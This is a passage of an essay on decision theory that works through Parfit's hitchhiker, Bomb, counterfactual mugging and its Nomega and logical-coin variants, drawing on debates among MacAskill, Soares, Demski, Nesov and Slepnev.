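The main objection to paying is that, by the time the hitchhiker pays, she knows she is giving money away for nothing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) calls the principle behind this objection Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each action would yield, she should choose the action that yields the most. In the city, the hitchhiker knows that she is safe and that the driver can't make her pay, so under this principle, she should keep her $10,000.

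MacAskill supports the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she forecast that the agent would take the right one. If she had forecast that the agent would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. The predictor left a note explaining this, and her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever forecast her behaviour again. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the agent to take the left box. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong.

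The rule's recommendation depends on what the predictor forecast. If she forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, an agent whose policy is to take the left box will find a bomb there only once in a trillion trillion cases, and will save $100 in all the others. That policy is better on average unless burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $100 trillion trillion. A commenter on MacAskill's post describes another version, in which the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when there is a bomb, because a bomb would mean the predictor had made a mistake. The rule agrees with Guaranteed Payoffs in this version but not in the first, where anyone who accepts the rule has to accept that an agent who sees the bomb should take the left box and burn to death.

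Abram Demski replied that Bomb is written from the point of view of someone who has already updated on seeing the bomb. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents predictably come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in that whole process. For the hitchhiker, the process includes the driver's decision in the desert.

MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by her earlier probabilities, but that she should obviously have the hummus. Demski replies that the policy of choosing whichever sandwich one likes does best even by the earlier probabilities. This is right, for the same reason that Dai's agent could use the colours of the balls it had seen. But the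 reply doesn't resolve Bomb, where the best policy by the earlier probabilities conflicts with what the agent would choose after updating.

MacAskill prefers a view close to Parfit's. He would judge acts and people separately, so the hitchhiker can be right to be the kind of person who pays even though paying is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unstable. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed, without the planning and expense that a real commitment can require. They add that new information shouldn't make a rational agent expect to do worse. An evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she knows seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes.

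Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can grant the value of committing and still reject the conclusion, because a commitment made in the desert gets the hitchhiker a ride, while the payment in the city gets her nothing more. Carlsmith thinks there may be little of substance left to dispute, since both sides agree that she should, if she can, become someone who pays. If it were the only way to get the ride, he would strap a bomb to his arm that would go off unless he paid, and he asks why he shouldn't just learn to pay without the bomb. He suspects the remaining question is whether to call the payment "rational".

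But the two sides still disagree about what someone should do if she reaches the city without having committed. Under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money, while under the rule she should pay if the driver's forecast depended on what she would decide.

### Whether she could refuse

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, denies that the hitchhiker gives up a guaranteed payoff. He compares her to an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent can't defect while the copy cooperates, even if it can imagine doing so. Similarly, if the driver predicts accurately, nobody reaches the city and then refuses to pay. Soares thinks that when the hitchhiker considers refusing, she should picture herself dying in the desert rather than staying in the city, and paying is better than dying.

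He also imagines someone who offers you either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and tells you that you will choose the bonk. The cookie seems better, but taking it would make the description of the problem false, so you need to know what would happen in that case before you choose. The hitchhiker can likewise infer from her arrival that she is going to pay, and in the story, people who wouldn't pay die in the desert.

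*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post, shows why the driver's reliability matters. If he predicts perfectly, asking what a person who never pays should do in town starts from a contradiction, from which anything follows. But suppose he picks a random number from 1 to 10,000, takes anybody if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A person who never pays can now reach town, so imagining her there involves no contradiction. With the earlier payoffs, refusing is worth $100 on average and paying is worth $990,000.

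Soares handles imperfect drivers by splitting the problem into cases. When the number is 1, the agent gains $10,000 by refusing. Otherwise, refusing costs her the $990,000 she would have had as a payer. He says he has a proof, which he hasn't checked by machine, that anyone who disagrees with his kind of theory must disagree in cases where the predictor is perfect. His reason is that the competing theories agree about how to combine the cases.

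Carlsmith finds the division into cases useful but raises a doubt about it. The hitchhiker, already at the cash machine, could reason that refusing to pay would show she is in the case where refusing is fine, and so refuse without fear of dying in the desert. Soares replies that she is treating the driver's accuracy as something she controls. The version with the random number supports him, because nothing she does at the cash machine can change the number the driver picked. He adds that agents who reason this way would expect to die in any future case like this one, and would pay in advance to reason differently.

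Two other doubts are more serious. Carlsmith says a critic might find it false that the hitchhiker would be in the desert if she refused to pay, and might think a false claim about what would happen is worse than an odd claim about what is rational. Soares accepts this as a valid objection to his position, though he thinks the critic is the one who is wrong about what would happen. Carlsmith also points out that a correct forecast isn't enough, because a driver who tossed a coin and happened to be right wasn't responding to the hitchhiker at all. Soares had suggested treating an imperfect driver as someone who usually reasons perfectly and otherwise guesses. For example, a driver who reasons perfectly 95% of the time and tosses a coin the other 5% is right 97.5% of the time. He and Carlsmith agree that this substitution doesn't work in every problem.

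The rule doesn't need Soares's claim that refusal is impossible. It is compatible with the hitchhiker being able to refuse in the city and end up $10,000 richer, because it compares her policies from the driver's position in the desert, where her arrival isn't given. It therefore violates Guaranteed Payoffs outright. The defence is that, with a driver who is right 99% of the time, payers do far better on average than refusers. This won't persuade someone who thinks that only the hitchhiker's actual situation should count.

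Carlsmith's remaining worry is that an agent willing to take a guaranteed loss of money no longer has a basic check against absurd policies. The rule keeps part of that check, because the hitchhiker gives up the $10,000 only if the driver's decision depended on whether she would. If he would have taken anyone, she keeps the money.

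## Counterfactual mugging: what Omega knew when it fixed its offer

Vladimir Nesov posed counterfactual mugging on LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again. An agent that pays therefore gets nothing in return, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has at least got home alive.

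Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has come up tails, paying just costs $100. Nesov closes off two ways out. The agent could have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing, but it hears about the game only after the coin has landed. He also asks readers to assume that if there are many parallel worlds, the coin comes up tails in nearly all of them. The agent therefore can't console itself that another version of it is collecting the $10,000.

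Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega forecasts correctly with probability a, whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a) dollars. Paying is better if a is above 0.505.

LessWrong's reference page on counterfactual mugging calls it a "mixed-upside" case, unlike Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who reaches the city is better off for being someone who pays. In the mugging, being someone who pays benefits only an agent who sees heads, and an agent who sees tails would have kept $100 by being someone who refuses. Alice was in the same position as the agent who sees tails when she hid a Low card.

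A contributor to *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?* sees no inconsistency in advising people to bind themselves to pay before the coin is tossed, and also advising them to refuse if it has come up tails and they haven't bound themselves, since paying is part of a good gamble only before the toss. A commenter on Nesov's post tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that Omega apologizes to the agent, explaining that it would have handed over $10,000 but had simulated the agent and seen the agent refuse. Anyone who heard that would wish to be the sort of person who pays. A sceptic replied that the agent isn't in this situation, since the coin has already fallen the other way.

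An agent can refuse to pay without breaking a plan. Commenters on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* discuss "sophisticated choice", a standard philosophical theory in which an agent foresees what it will later want to do and plans around it. Such an agent knows it would refuse, so it never plans to pay. One participant replied that the agent still wouldn't endorse its own way of choosing, because if it could rebuild itself before hearing how the coin fell, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

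### When Omega looked at the coin

Under the rule, the agent takes as given what Omega knew, but Omega knew different things at different times. Suppose we use what it knew when it predicted the agent's behaviour. Nesov's wording, "given that the coin came up tails, it decided to ask", suggests that Omega had already seen the result by then. If so, its information cell at that moment contains only situations in which the coin came up tails. Paying loses the agent $100 in all of them, so on a literal reading of the rule, the agent refuses.

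But this reading violates condition (ii), that nothing in one of the party's cells depends on what the agent would do in another. If the coin had come up heads, Omega's cell would have contained only heads, and the agent would have received $10,000 or nothing depending on what it would do on tails. An agent that maximizes separately within each cell ignores this dependence and gives up $4,950 on average.

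The usual verdict in favour of paying depends on what Omega knew earlier, when it settled how it would respond to each policy. If it did so before the toss, both results were still possible given what it knew, and paying is the better policy. In the card game, too, we judged policies by what Bob knew before the deal.

Some versions of the story make the timing explicit. *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) quotes one from Scott Alexander's blog in which God says, "Yesterday I decided that I would flip a coin today". God had also decided to ask for $5 on heads, and on tails to give $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid the $5. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* similarly restated the marble puzzle so that Omega makes both decisions before looking at the marble. Another participant explained that the relevant probability of the coin landing on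 a given side is conditional on someone having thrown it, not on the agent now facing the request. This matches the rule if Omega fixed its offer before the throw.

A more ordinary example from the comments on Nesov's post shows why the moment matters. A company is selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you. It loses, and the friend asks for the $100 back. One commenter thought you would owe it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the friend bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to protect, and that the friend hadn't made your share of any winnings conditional on your being willing to pay for a loss. Suppose we add that condition and ignore the friendship. There is still a good case for paying if the friend bought the ticket unscratched, but hardly any if the friend had already scratched it and knew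 it was worthless.

### How much Omega knew

Omega could also have had some evidence about the coin when it fixed its offer. Let q be the probability of tails given that evidence. Paying is then worth

10,000(1 − q) − 100q

dollars, which is positive if q is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.9901. As in the game with the disputed deck, q should be the agent's own probability given Omega's evidence.

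| What Omega knew about the coin when it fixed its offer | Average value of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except that it was fair | $4,950 | Pay |
| Tails was 90% likely | $910 | Pay |
| Tails was 99% likely | $1 | Pay |
| Tails was 99.9% likely | −$89.90 | Refuse |
| The coin had come up tails | −$100 | Refuse |

In the mugging, paying becomes more attractive if Omega knows more about the agent, because its forecast is more reliable, but less attractive if Omega knows more about the coin before it fixes its offer. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) considers Newcomb's problem with an agent called Emma and an Omega that has different data. Emma seems to prefer one box more strongly as Omega's data increase relative to hers, and both boxes more strongly as hers increase relative to Omega's. According to the paper, nobody has proved this for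 the general case.

The last row of the table needs more care, because it matters what Omega would have done after heads. Suppose the idea of the offer occurred to it only because it saw tails, and it would have done nothing after heads. Then the $10,000 was never available, and an agent that judges policies by its full prior will refuse too. (An honest Omega couldn't claim in this case that it would have paid.)

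Suppose Omega looks at the coin without any plan, but would have decided to reward people who would have paid on tails if it had seen heads. Its claim about heads is then true. Under the rule, the agent still refuses, because Omega knew the result when it decided. By the full prior, paying is still worth $4,950. So the two standards disagree, and condition (ii) fails even if we pick the moment correctly.

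A defender of paying could argue that Omega's character settled how it would respond to each result before the toss. That is plausible if one could have foreseen both responses. But we would then have to ask what Omega knew before it had thought about the offer, and it is unclear how far back to look. Evaluating a policy by what the counterparty knew works best when the counterparty actually makes a decision at a definite moment.

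A symmetric version of the problem shows more clearly what can go wrong if one uses the moment of prediction. LessWrong credits it to Chris Leong and a contributor called Cousin_it, who came up with it independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin fallen the other way. An agent that pays on both sides always ends up with $9,900. An agent that takes the actual result as given refuses on heads, because it would then prefer to be an agent that pays only on tails. It refuses on tails for the corresponding reason, so it always ends up with nothing.

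This is good evidence against taking the coin as given when Omega fixed its offer before the toss. It is weaker evidence for paying in Nesov's original case, because an agent that refuses after tails in that case has $100 more than one that pays, whereas nobody gains from refusing in the symmetric version.

### The same coin every week

In 2024, Abram Demski described a version in which Omega comes back every week to ask for payment on the same coin flip. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If each week's money counts equally, the original calculation applies to every visit. But Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week.

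The rule's recommendation depends on when Omega made its plan. If Omega committed to the whole series before the toss, the agent should pay every week. If Omega decides each week whether to make another offer, the agent should pay only the first time, because Omega already knows the result when it makes the second offer.

Demski also sketched a different approach, which treats the choice of how often to pay as a bargain between the heads and tails possibilities. Suppose Omega comes five times and the agent starts with $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads. Demski picks the k that maximizes the product of these amounts, which is a standard way of modelling a bargain. Paying twice gives $300 and $20,500, with a product of 6.15 million, while paying three times gives $200 and $30,500, with a product of 6.1 million. So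 the agent pays only twice. He calls this analysis hand-wavy, and it drops the assumption that every dollar counts equally. But it fits the intuition that there should be a limit to how much is sacrificed in one possibility for the sake of another.

### Nomega

All these calculations assume that the agent is dealing with Omega. An agent that judges policies by its full prior has to evaluate them from before it met Omega, when it could have met something else. In the comments on Nesov's post, a contributor called Caspian introduced a rival being, No-mega (also spelled Nomega). Nomega describes counterfactual mugging to the agent and, without asking it to do anything, predicts whether it would have paid if it had met Omega instead and been asked for the $100. Nomega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

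Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about Nomega. So he would get Nomega's money only if Nomega predicted what he would do if he knew about it. His reply correctly identifies which forecast matters, but the problem remains, because an agent can take Nomega into account without having met it and refuse Omega for that reason.

Caspian then asked what policy the agent should choose before opening a magic box that releases Nomega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega. Another commenter worked out the answer for rewards ten times as large as the payment: the agent should be someone who pays Omega only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's amounts, the condition is

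4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

so the threshold is about 33%. If the two beings are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 on average and refusing is worth $5,000.

More generally, let m be the prior probability of facing Omega's game and n the prior probability of meeting Nomega instead. By the full prior, the agent should pay only if

4,950m > 10,000n,

which means that n must be less than 0.495m. The agent uses this comparison even when it can see that it has met Omega, because it doesn't take that fact as given.

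One reply is that other imaginary beings cancel Nomega out, because for every being that rewards refusal, we can imagine another that rewards payment. Someone who revived the LessWrong thread long afterwards added a MetaOmega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would get nothing from Nomega. But the agent needs a reason to think that the probabilities roughly balance, and being able to imagine both beings doesn't provide one.

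A better reply is that Nomega is less likely than Omega. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* (UDT is updateless decision theory), a commenter says that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. One way to support this is to give each possible world a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. A description of Nomega has to include how it reacts to Omega's offer, so it is probably longer than a description of Omega. If it is one bit longer, n is half of m and refusing is still slightly better, but if it is two bits longer, n is a quarter of m and paying is better.

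Two bits is very little, so this works well against a Nomega that offers $10,000. It works less well if the reward can be any size, because a short description can specify an enormous number. A slightly more complicated rival could then offer a reward large enough to far outweigh its low probability. The agent would need an upper limit on utility, or some other reason to give such rivals less weight.

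The background of the story also affects m. Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment and often asked such questions. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly imagined a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this kind. For an agent using its full prior, these details can determine whether it should pay if it learned them before the point from which it judges policies. If it learned them later, they are more observations that it has to set aside.

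### Lizard worlds

Demski's essay contains a rival that affects more than one decision. Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in a world ruled by lizards. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They greatly reward any agent whose policy matches what an ordinary updating agent would do, including on Earth. (They make an exception for how the agent responds to their own reward, since that is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.)

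If the agent is certain to face Omega's game should it live on Earth, paying is worth $2,475 by this prior. The lizards need to offer only a little over $4,950 to make refusing better. If m is again the probability of facing Omega's game, ℓ is the probability of the lizard world and R is the value of its reward, the agent should pay only if

4,950m > ℓR.

An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting Omega and a one-in-a-million chance of living among the lizards will refuse Omega if the reward is worth more than $4.95 million. It will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it gets that it lives on Earth.

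Demski argues more broadly that an agent needs a prior covering many possible worlds if it is to learn which one it is in. But such a prior will contain many strange worlds, and some may reward the agent for what it does in other worlds. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually assume that its prior contains no worlds that interfere in this way.

A commenter objected that agents who update have a similar problem. Someone might never eat an apple because a god who otherwise never intervenes may reward abstainers after death. Demski agreed that every theory has this problem, but argued that updateless agents have it significantly worse because they also keep caring about the lizards, while an updating agent stops once it knows that it lives on Earth. Another commenter suggested that worlds with anti-lizards would cancel out the lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated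 his case, but still thought that an updateless agent with a broad prior would often respond more to such possibilities than to what it knew about its own situation.

### Taking Omega as given

Under the rule, these rivals mostly stop affecting the calculation. When Omega fixed its offer, it knew that it existed and that it wasn't in a world ruled by lizards. The agent takes both facts as given, so n and ℓ become zero, and paying is worth $4,950 again.

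One kind of Nomega remains, because Omega may not know whether Nomega also exists and is secretly watching. If the probability that it is, given what Omega knew, is ν, the agent should pay only if ν is below 0.495. This condition is much easier to meet, because refusing is now right only if Nomega is likely in a world that already contains Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly observed that seeing Omega should be considerably more probable than seeing Omega while Nomega is watching.

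The rule also answers a dilemma that *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* poses for defenders of paying. Omega can convince the agent that it exists only after they have met. If the agent may update on the meeting, it is unclear why it should not update on the coin as well. If it may not, it should follow the best policy by its original prior, which might favour Nomega. Under the rule, the agent updates on Omega's existence but not on the coin, because when Omega fixed its offer it knew that it existed but not how the coin would land.

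Another participant thought the dilemma rested on a misunderstanding of what thought experiments are for. They test particular features of a theory, so we can agree to disregard other situations. If an agent's prior made anti-muggers likelier than muggers, we should change the thought experiment. This is a fair way to use the case in an argument, because if we could add any other situations we liked, we could make an updateless agent do almost anything in almost any problem. But it doesn't help an agent that has to decide what to do, because the agent can't rule out those situations by stipulation.

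As a partial alternative, *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that agents revise their prior when they become aware of a new possibility. This prevents an agent from ignoring Omega just because its old prior left Omega out. But if the agent has also thought of Nomega, its revised prior will include both, and it still has to compare their probabilities.

To use the rule, the agent must know that Omega exists. When commenters on Nesov's post changed Omega's demand from $100 to murdering 15 people, one of them objected that an agent who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. Condition (i) then fails, because Omega would know something that the agent doesn't. The agent has to consider that Omega may not exist, which gives it an excellent reason to refuse when the demand is murder.

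The main objection to taking Omega as given is that the agent loses expected value under its own full prior. Condition (ii) fails, since what happens in Nomega's world depends on what the agent would do in Omega's. If the two beings are equally likely, an agent that follows the rule gets $2,475 on average, while one that refuses Omega gets $5,000. Before meeting either of them, an agent that trusted this prior would pay up to $2,525 to become one that refuses Omega. Defenders of paying make the same complaint about agents that refuse after seeing tails, so they can't easily dismiss it here. They also can't say that Nomega isn't responding to the agent's policy, because it responds just as Omega does. The rule favours Omega only because the agent has met Omega.

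The best defence is that the agent may have little reason to trust its prior about such beings. Demski argues that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its current ones, even though it doesn't yet know what they will be. He is answering an imagined critic who says that an agent must trust its prior because the prior is its most accurate description of reality. He also notes that decision problems usually assume that the prior is correct, for example that the coin really is fair. Long experience with coins supports a probability of one half, but nothing comparable supports an estimate of how common Nomegas are, so a loss of $2,525 calculated from that estimate may not mean much.

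This defence depends on how poor the estimate is. Suppose half of the agent's acquaintances had met Omega and half had met Nomega, and all of them had reliable records of what happened. Before it knew which being it would meet, the agent would have good evidence that a policy of paying does worse on average than a policy of refusing. If it then met Omega and followed the rule, it would still pay despite this evidence.

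## Facts that can be calculated: logical coins and weaker predictors

An agent can't find out how common Nomegas are just by thinking, but given enough time it can resolve some of its other uncertainties that way. A logical coin is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, used as a coin by someone who hasn't calculated it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) uses one in counterfactual mugging, with an odd digit counting as heads and an even digit as tails. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, so it asks for $100.

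Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to think odd is more likely than even, so a policy of paying still seems to be worth $4,950. But the 10,000th digit of pi is even and, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different. This causes two problems for the rule's formula. The weights P(ω | C) cover the situations that Omega couldn't tell apart when it fixed its offer. If we allow only logically consistent situations, the digit is even in all of them, so the agent should refuse however little Omega had calculated. To treat the digit like a coin, we have to include impossible situations and give them probabilities. We then also need U(f, ω) for those situations, which means deciding what Omega and the agent would do if mathematics were different. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions "logical counterfactuals" and list them, alongside policy selection, as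 a promising subject for research.

### What Omega does when the digit is odd

Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit instead, which is 5. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit were even. An agent might try to exploit this with the policy "pay when asked, unless my own calculation shows that the digit is even". If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd and Omega only forecasts what the agent will actually do, it will predict that the agent calculates "odd" and is willing to pay, so the agent seems to get the $10,000.

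Nesov argues that this doesn't work, because he assumes Omega evaluates the other case differently. He represents the agent as a program, part of which calculates whether the digit is odd. Omega replaces that part with the answer "even" and runs the altered program. The clever agent now refuses, so Omega gives it nothing. On this assumption, being able to calculate the digit doesn't excuse an agent from paying.

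The following averages, a reconstruction with Nesov's amounts, treat odd and even as equally likely.

| Agent's policy | Omega forecasts what the agent really does | Omega replaces the result of the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay unless its own calculation shows "even" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

So an agent may use its own calculation if Omega forecasts in the first way, but it loses $4,950 on average by doing so if Omega forecasts in the second. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that Omega could instead run the agent's program and tell it, falsely, that the digit is even. That case at least has a definite result, since a clever agent that checks will discover that the digit is odd and pay. It again averages $5,000.

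The LessWrong post *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) reaches a similar result for an idealized reasoner powerful enough to know the distant digit already. The reasoner refuses when Omega's reward exists only in an impossible world, and gets Omega to pay when the reward is real. The post also gives a reason to doubt that Omega could perform Nesov's surgery on such a reasoner, which may calculate pi by many methods at once, including encrypted and self-checking ones. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

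Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognizes. Then an agent that calculates pi in a disguised way still finds that the digit is odd and gets the reward, while an agent that calculates it openly gets nothing. The post calls this problem unfair because the payoff depends on how the agents think rather than what they do. It also fails Arbital's definition of fairness for updateless theories, which lets the payoff depend only on the agent's behaviour given its possible inputs.

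Nesov's critics also asked whether an agent should pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit of pi. Omega would have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The reply in the thread was that most of what an agent knows doesn't depend on the 10,000th digit of pi, so we can trace its knowledge of that digit to one procedure and change it there. The parity of a small number affects far more of the agent's reasoning, so it is much harder to change. One critic concluded that such questions have no objective answer, and that Omega's verdict depends on the details of its own program. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to get the reward, so no way of making decisions is stable if we count these problems.

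Another commenter defended paying without supposing that a mathematical truth could be otherwise. If Omega simulates copies of the agent with altered calculation results, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is itself one of those copies. It should therefore act as if it didn't know whether the digit is even. This is a good argument if Omega does use altered copies, but it gives no reason to pay an Omega that predicts in some other way.

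Nesov also describes a version that needs no impossible situations. If Omega chooses at random which digit to ask about, it could have asked about the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th. Both situations are possible, and Omega can find out what the agent would do in either one by giving it the corresponding number. The random choice of number then works exactly like an ordinary coin toss.

### Had not calculated, or could not calculate

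Omega has no way of knowing the result of an ordinary coin toss beforehand. With a logical coin, it might not have calculated the result even though it easily could have. Suppose Omega bases its offer on whether the digits of 7,919 × 6,841 add up to an even number, and fixes the offer before doing the multiplication. If an agent should set aside whatever Omega *had not* calculated, the agent should pay when the sum turns out to be even. If it should set aside only what Omega *could not* calculate, it should keep its money.

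For logical coins, "had not calculated" is the better reading. A friend who buys you a lottery ticket could scratch it before offering it to you, but if they don't, the offer can't depend on whether it wins. "Could not calculate" also needs a time limit. Without one, Omega could calculate any digit of pi, so it could respond to all of them and no agent would ever pay. The obvious limit is the time Omega actually spent before it fixed its offer, which takes us back to what it had calculated.

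Omega's abilities still matter as evidence about what it did. One of Nesov's commenters worried that an Omega that already knew the digit could reliably take money from the agent. The reply was that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. In the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, another commenter would cooperate if Omega had used a quantum coin to choose a digit between the 1st and the 84th, but thought the answer would depend on Omega's motives if it had searched for a round-looking position where the digit had the parity it wanted.

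Suppose the agent thinks, before it hears from Omega, that there is a probability s that Omega will search for an even digit so that it can always ask for money. Otherwise, Omega picks a digit without looking. Paying is then worth

4,950(1 − s) − 100s

dollars on average, which is positive if s is below about 0.98. With a reward of only $300, paying is worth 100(1 − s) − 100s dollars, so the agent should refuse if it thinks Omega is more likely than not to cheat.

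Omega's ignorance of a digit may not be enough to justify paying if the agent's own prior already includes that digit. In Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), an AI starts with a million digits of pi in its database, while the human it is meant to help knows at most a hundred. Omega offers counterfactual mugging on a digit that only the AI knows. The AI refuses, although the human wishes it would pay. A commenter suggested that perhaps one should pay, whatever one knows, as long as Omega was uncertain about the digit when it decided what game to propose, and asked why the AI couldn't reason this way too. Demski agreed that Omega's uncertainty was part of the argument for paying, but said that the agent has to be uncertain as well, because it has no reason to pay if its prior already implies that Omega will ask for money.

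The rule has a gap here because conditioning on what Omega knew can add information to the agent's prior but can't remove any. If P gives an even digit a probability of 1, so does P(· | C). Alice can go back to the probabilities she had before she saw her card, but Demski's AI has known the digit since it started. To follow the rule, it must construct probabilities for an agent that lacks this one fact but still knows enough arithmetic to compare the policies. That state of knowledge is much harder to specify than Alice's earlier one.

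Demski proposes that the AI judge policies by the human's probabilities. A commenter objected that if the AI knew the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket even if the human would disapprove. Demski replied that a human who thinks the AI's beliefs about lotteries are reliable will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the AI knows the winning numbers. The human doesn't need to know the numbers, because the policy can depend on what the AI knows.

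*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a different test. An agent should take as given every fact that stays the same in the predictor's imagined alternative, and choose a policy for the rest. Suppose an agent sees a first bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1, and if it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid on 0. When Omega imagines the second bit coming out differently, it keeps the first bit the same.

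An agent that always pays gets 50 cents on average. If the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and if it is 0, paying loses 25 cents. So an agent that pays only if the first bit is 1 gets 62.5 cents on average. The same policy is best under the rule even if Omega hadn't seen the first bit, because the agent's policy can depend on that bit. The test also explains the table for Nesov's problem. An Omega that forecasts the agent's real behaviour doesn't change the digit, so the agent can use its calculation, while an Omega that performs surgery does change it.

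### Writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev (Cousin_it), who also proposed the symmetric version of the mugging, bases an argument for paying on the agent's own ignorance. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), he imagines an AI that has to write a program to face counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. The AI receives whatever the program earns. It can't calculate the digit itself, but the program will have all the computing power it needs. Slepnev says the AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. Writing a program that pays amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should therefore write a program that pays even if the program can prove that the digit is even.

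Slepnev adds that a good decision theory should do what it would have committed to doing, and that writing a successor is a way to model commitment. So an AI should also pay when it faces Omega directly, rather than through a successor, even if the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements forever and keep caring about worlds it knows to be impossible. Slepnev found this conclusion startling and asked whether it could be avoided.

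One way is to deny that an agent should always do what it would have committed to. When a reader asked for a proof that this is always best, another answered that there can't be one, since agents might be punished for making commitments. Even if we exclude such cases, the AI's reasons for writing a program that pays Omega may not be reasons for the AI to pay Omega itself. A commenter distinguished between the questions of what kind of AI to write and which decision theory to follow. The commenter thought fixed logical probabilities were very likely the right answer to the first question, but that the second was much harder. Parfit makes a similar distinction when he says it can be rational to become someone who acts irrationally.

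The argument also assumes that Omega can tell what the program would have done if the digit had been even. A commenter objected that a program that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd, so the program's behavior after verifying that the digit is even is undefined. Slepnev conceded the point and said that formulating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

Prompted by another comment, he then proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the program pays" and "if the digit is even, the program refuses" are both true, because a false statement implies anything. Omega would rely on whichever has the shorter proof. If a program simply pays whenever Omega asks, the proof that it pays is short. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even requires first proving that the digit is odd, which makes the proof much longer.

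This method fails if the digit is very easy to calculate, because both statements then have short proofs. When a commenter asked why the agent should lose money for that, the reply was that perhaps a fact only works as a logical coin if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. An AI that can see the answer immediately wouldn't have made the bet, so its successor has no reason to honour one.

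Another objection was that the AI should write a program that makes its decision depend on the digit. But Omega asks only when the digit has the losing parity, so the program can infer the parity from the request, and its only options are to pay or refuse. The critic accepted this and concluded that the program should refuse. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of two possible situations it is in, whereas an agent that calculates a digit learns that one of the situations is impossible. Slepnev first said that this difference refuted his argument, then changed his mind. The difference doesn't affect what the AI should write, because the AI can't yet tell which situation is impossible, but it does give the program a reason to disagree later with the AI that wrote it.

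Some readers doubted whether the AI could bet on the digit, since no consistent probabilities make the axioms certain but leave the digit of pi at 50%. The reply was that such probabilities can be consistent with what one has worked out so far. Another commenter imagined a safe that contains information about some ordinary fact and whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the mathematics, which makes it hard to justify treating all ordinary facts one way and all mathematical facts another.

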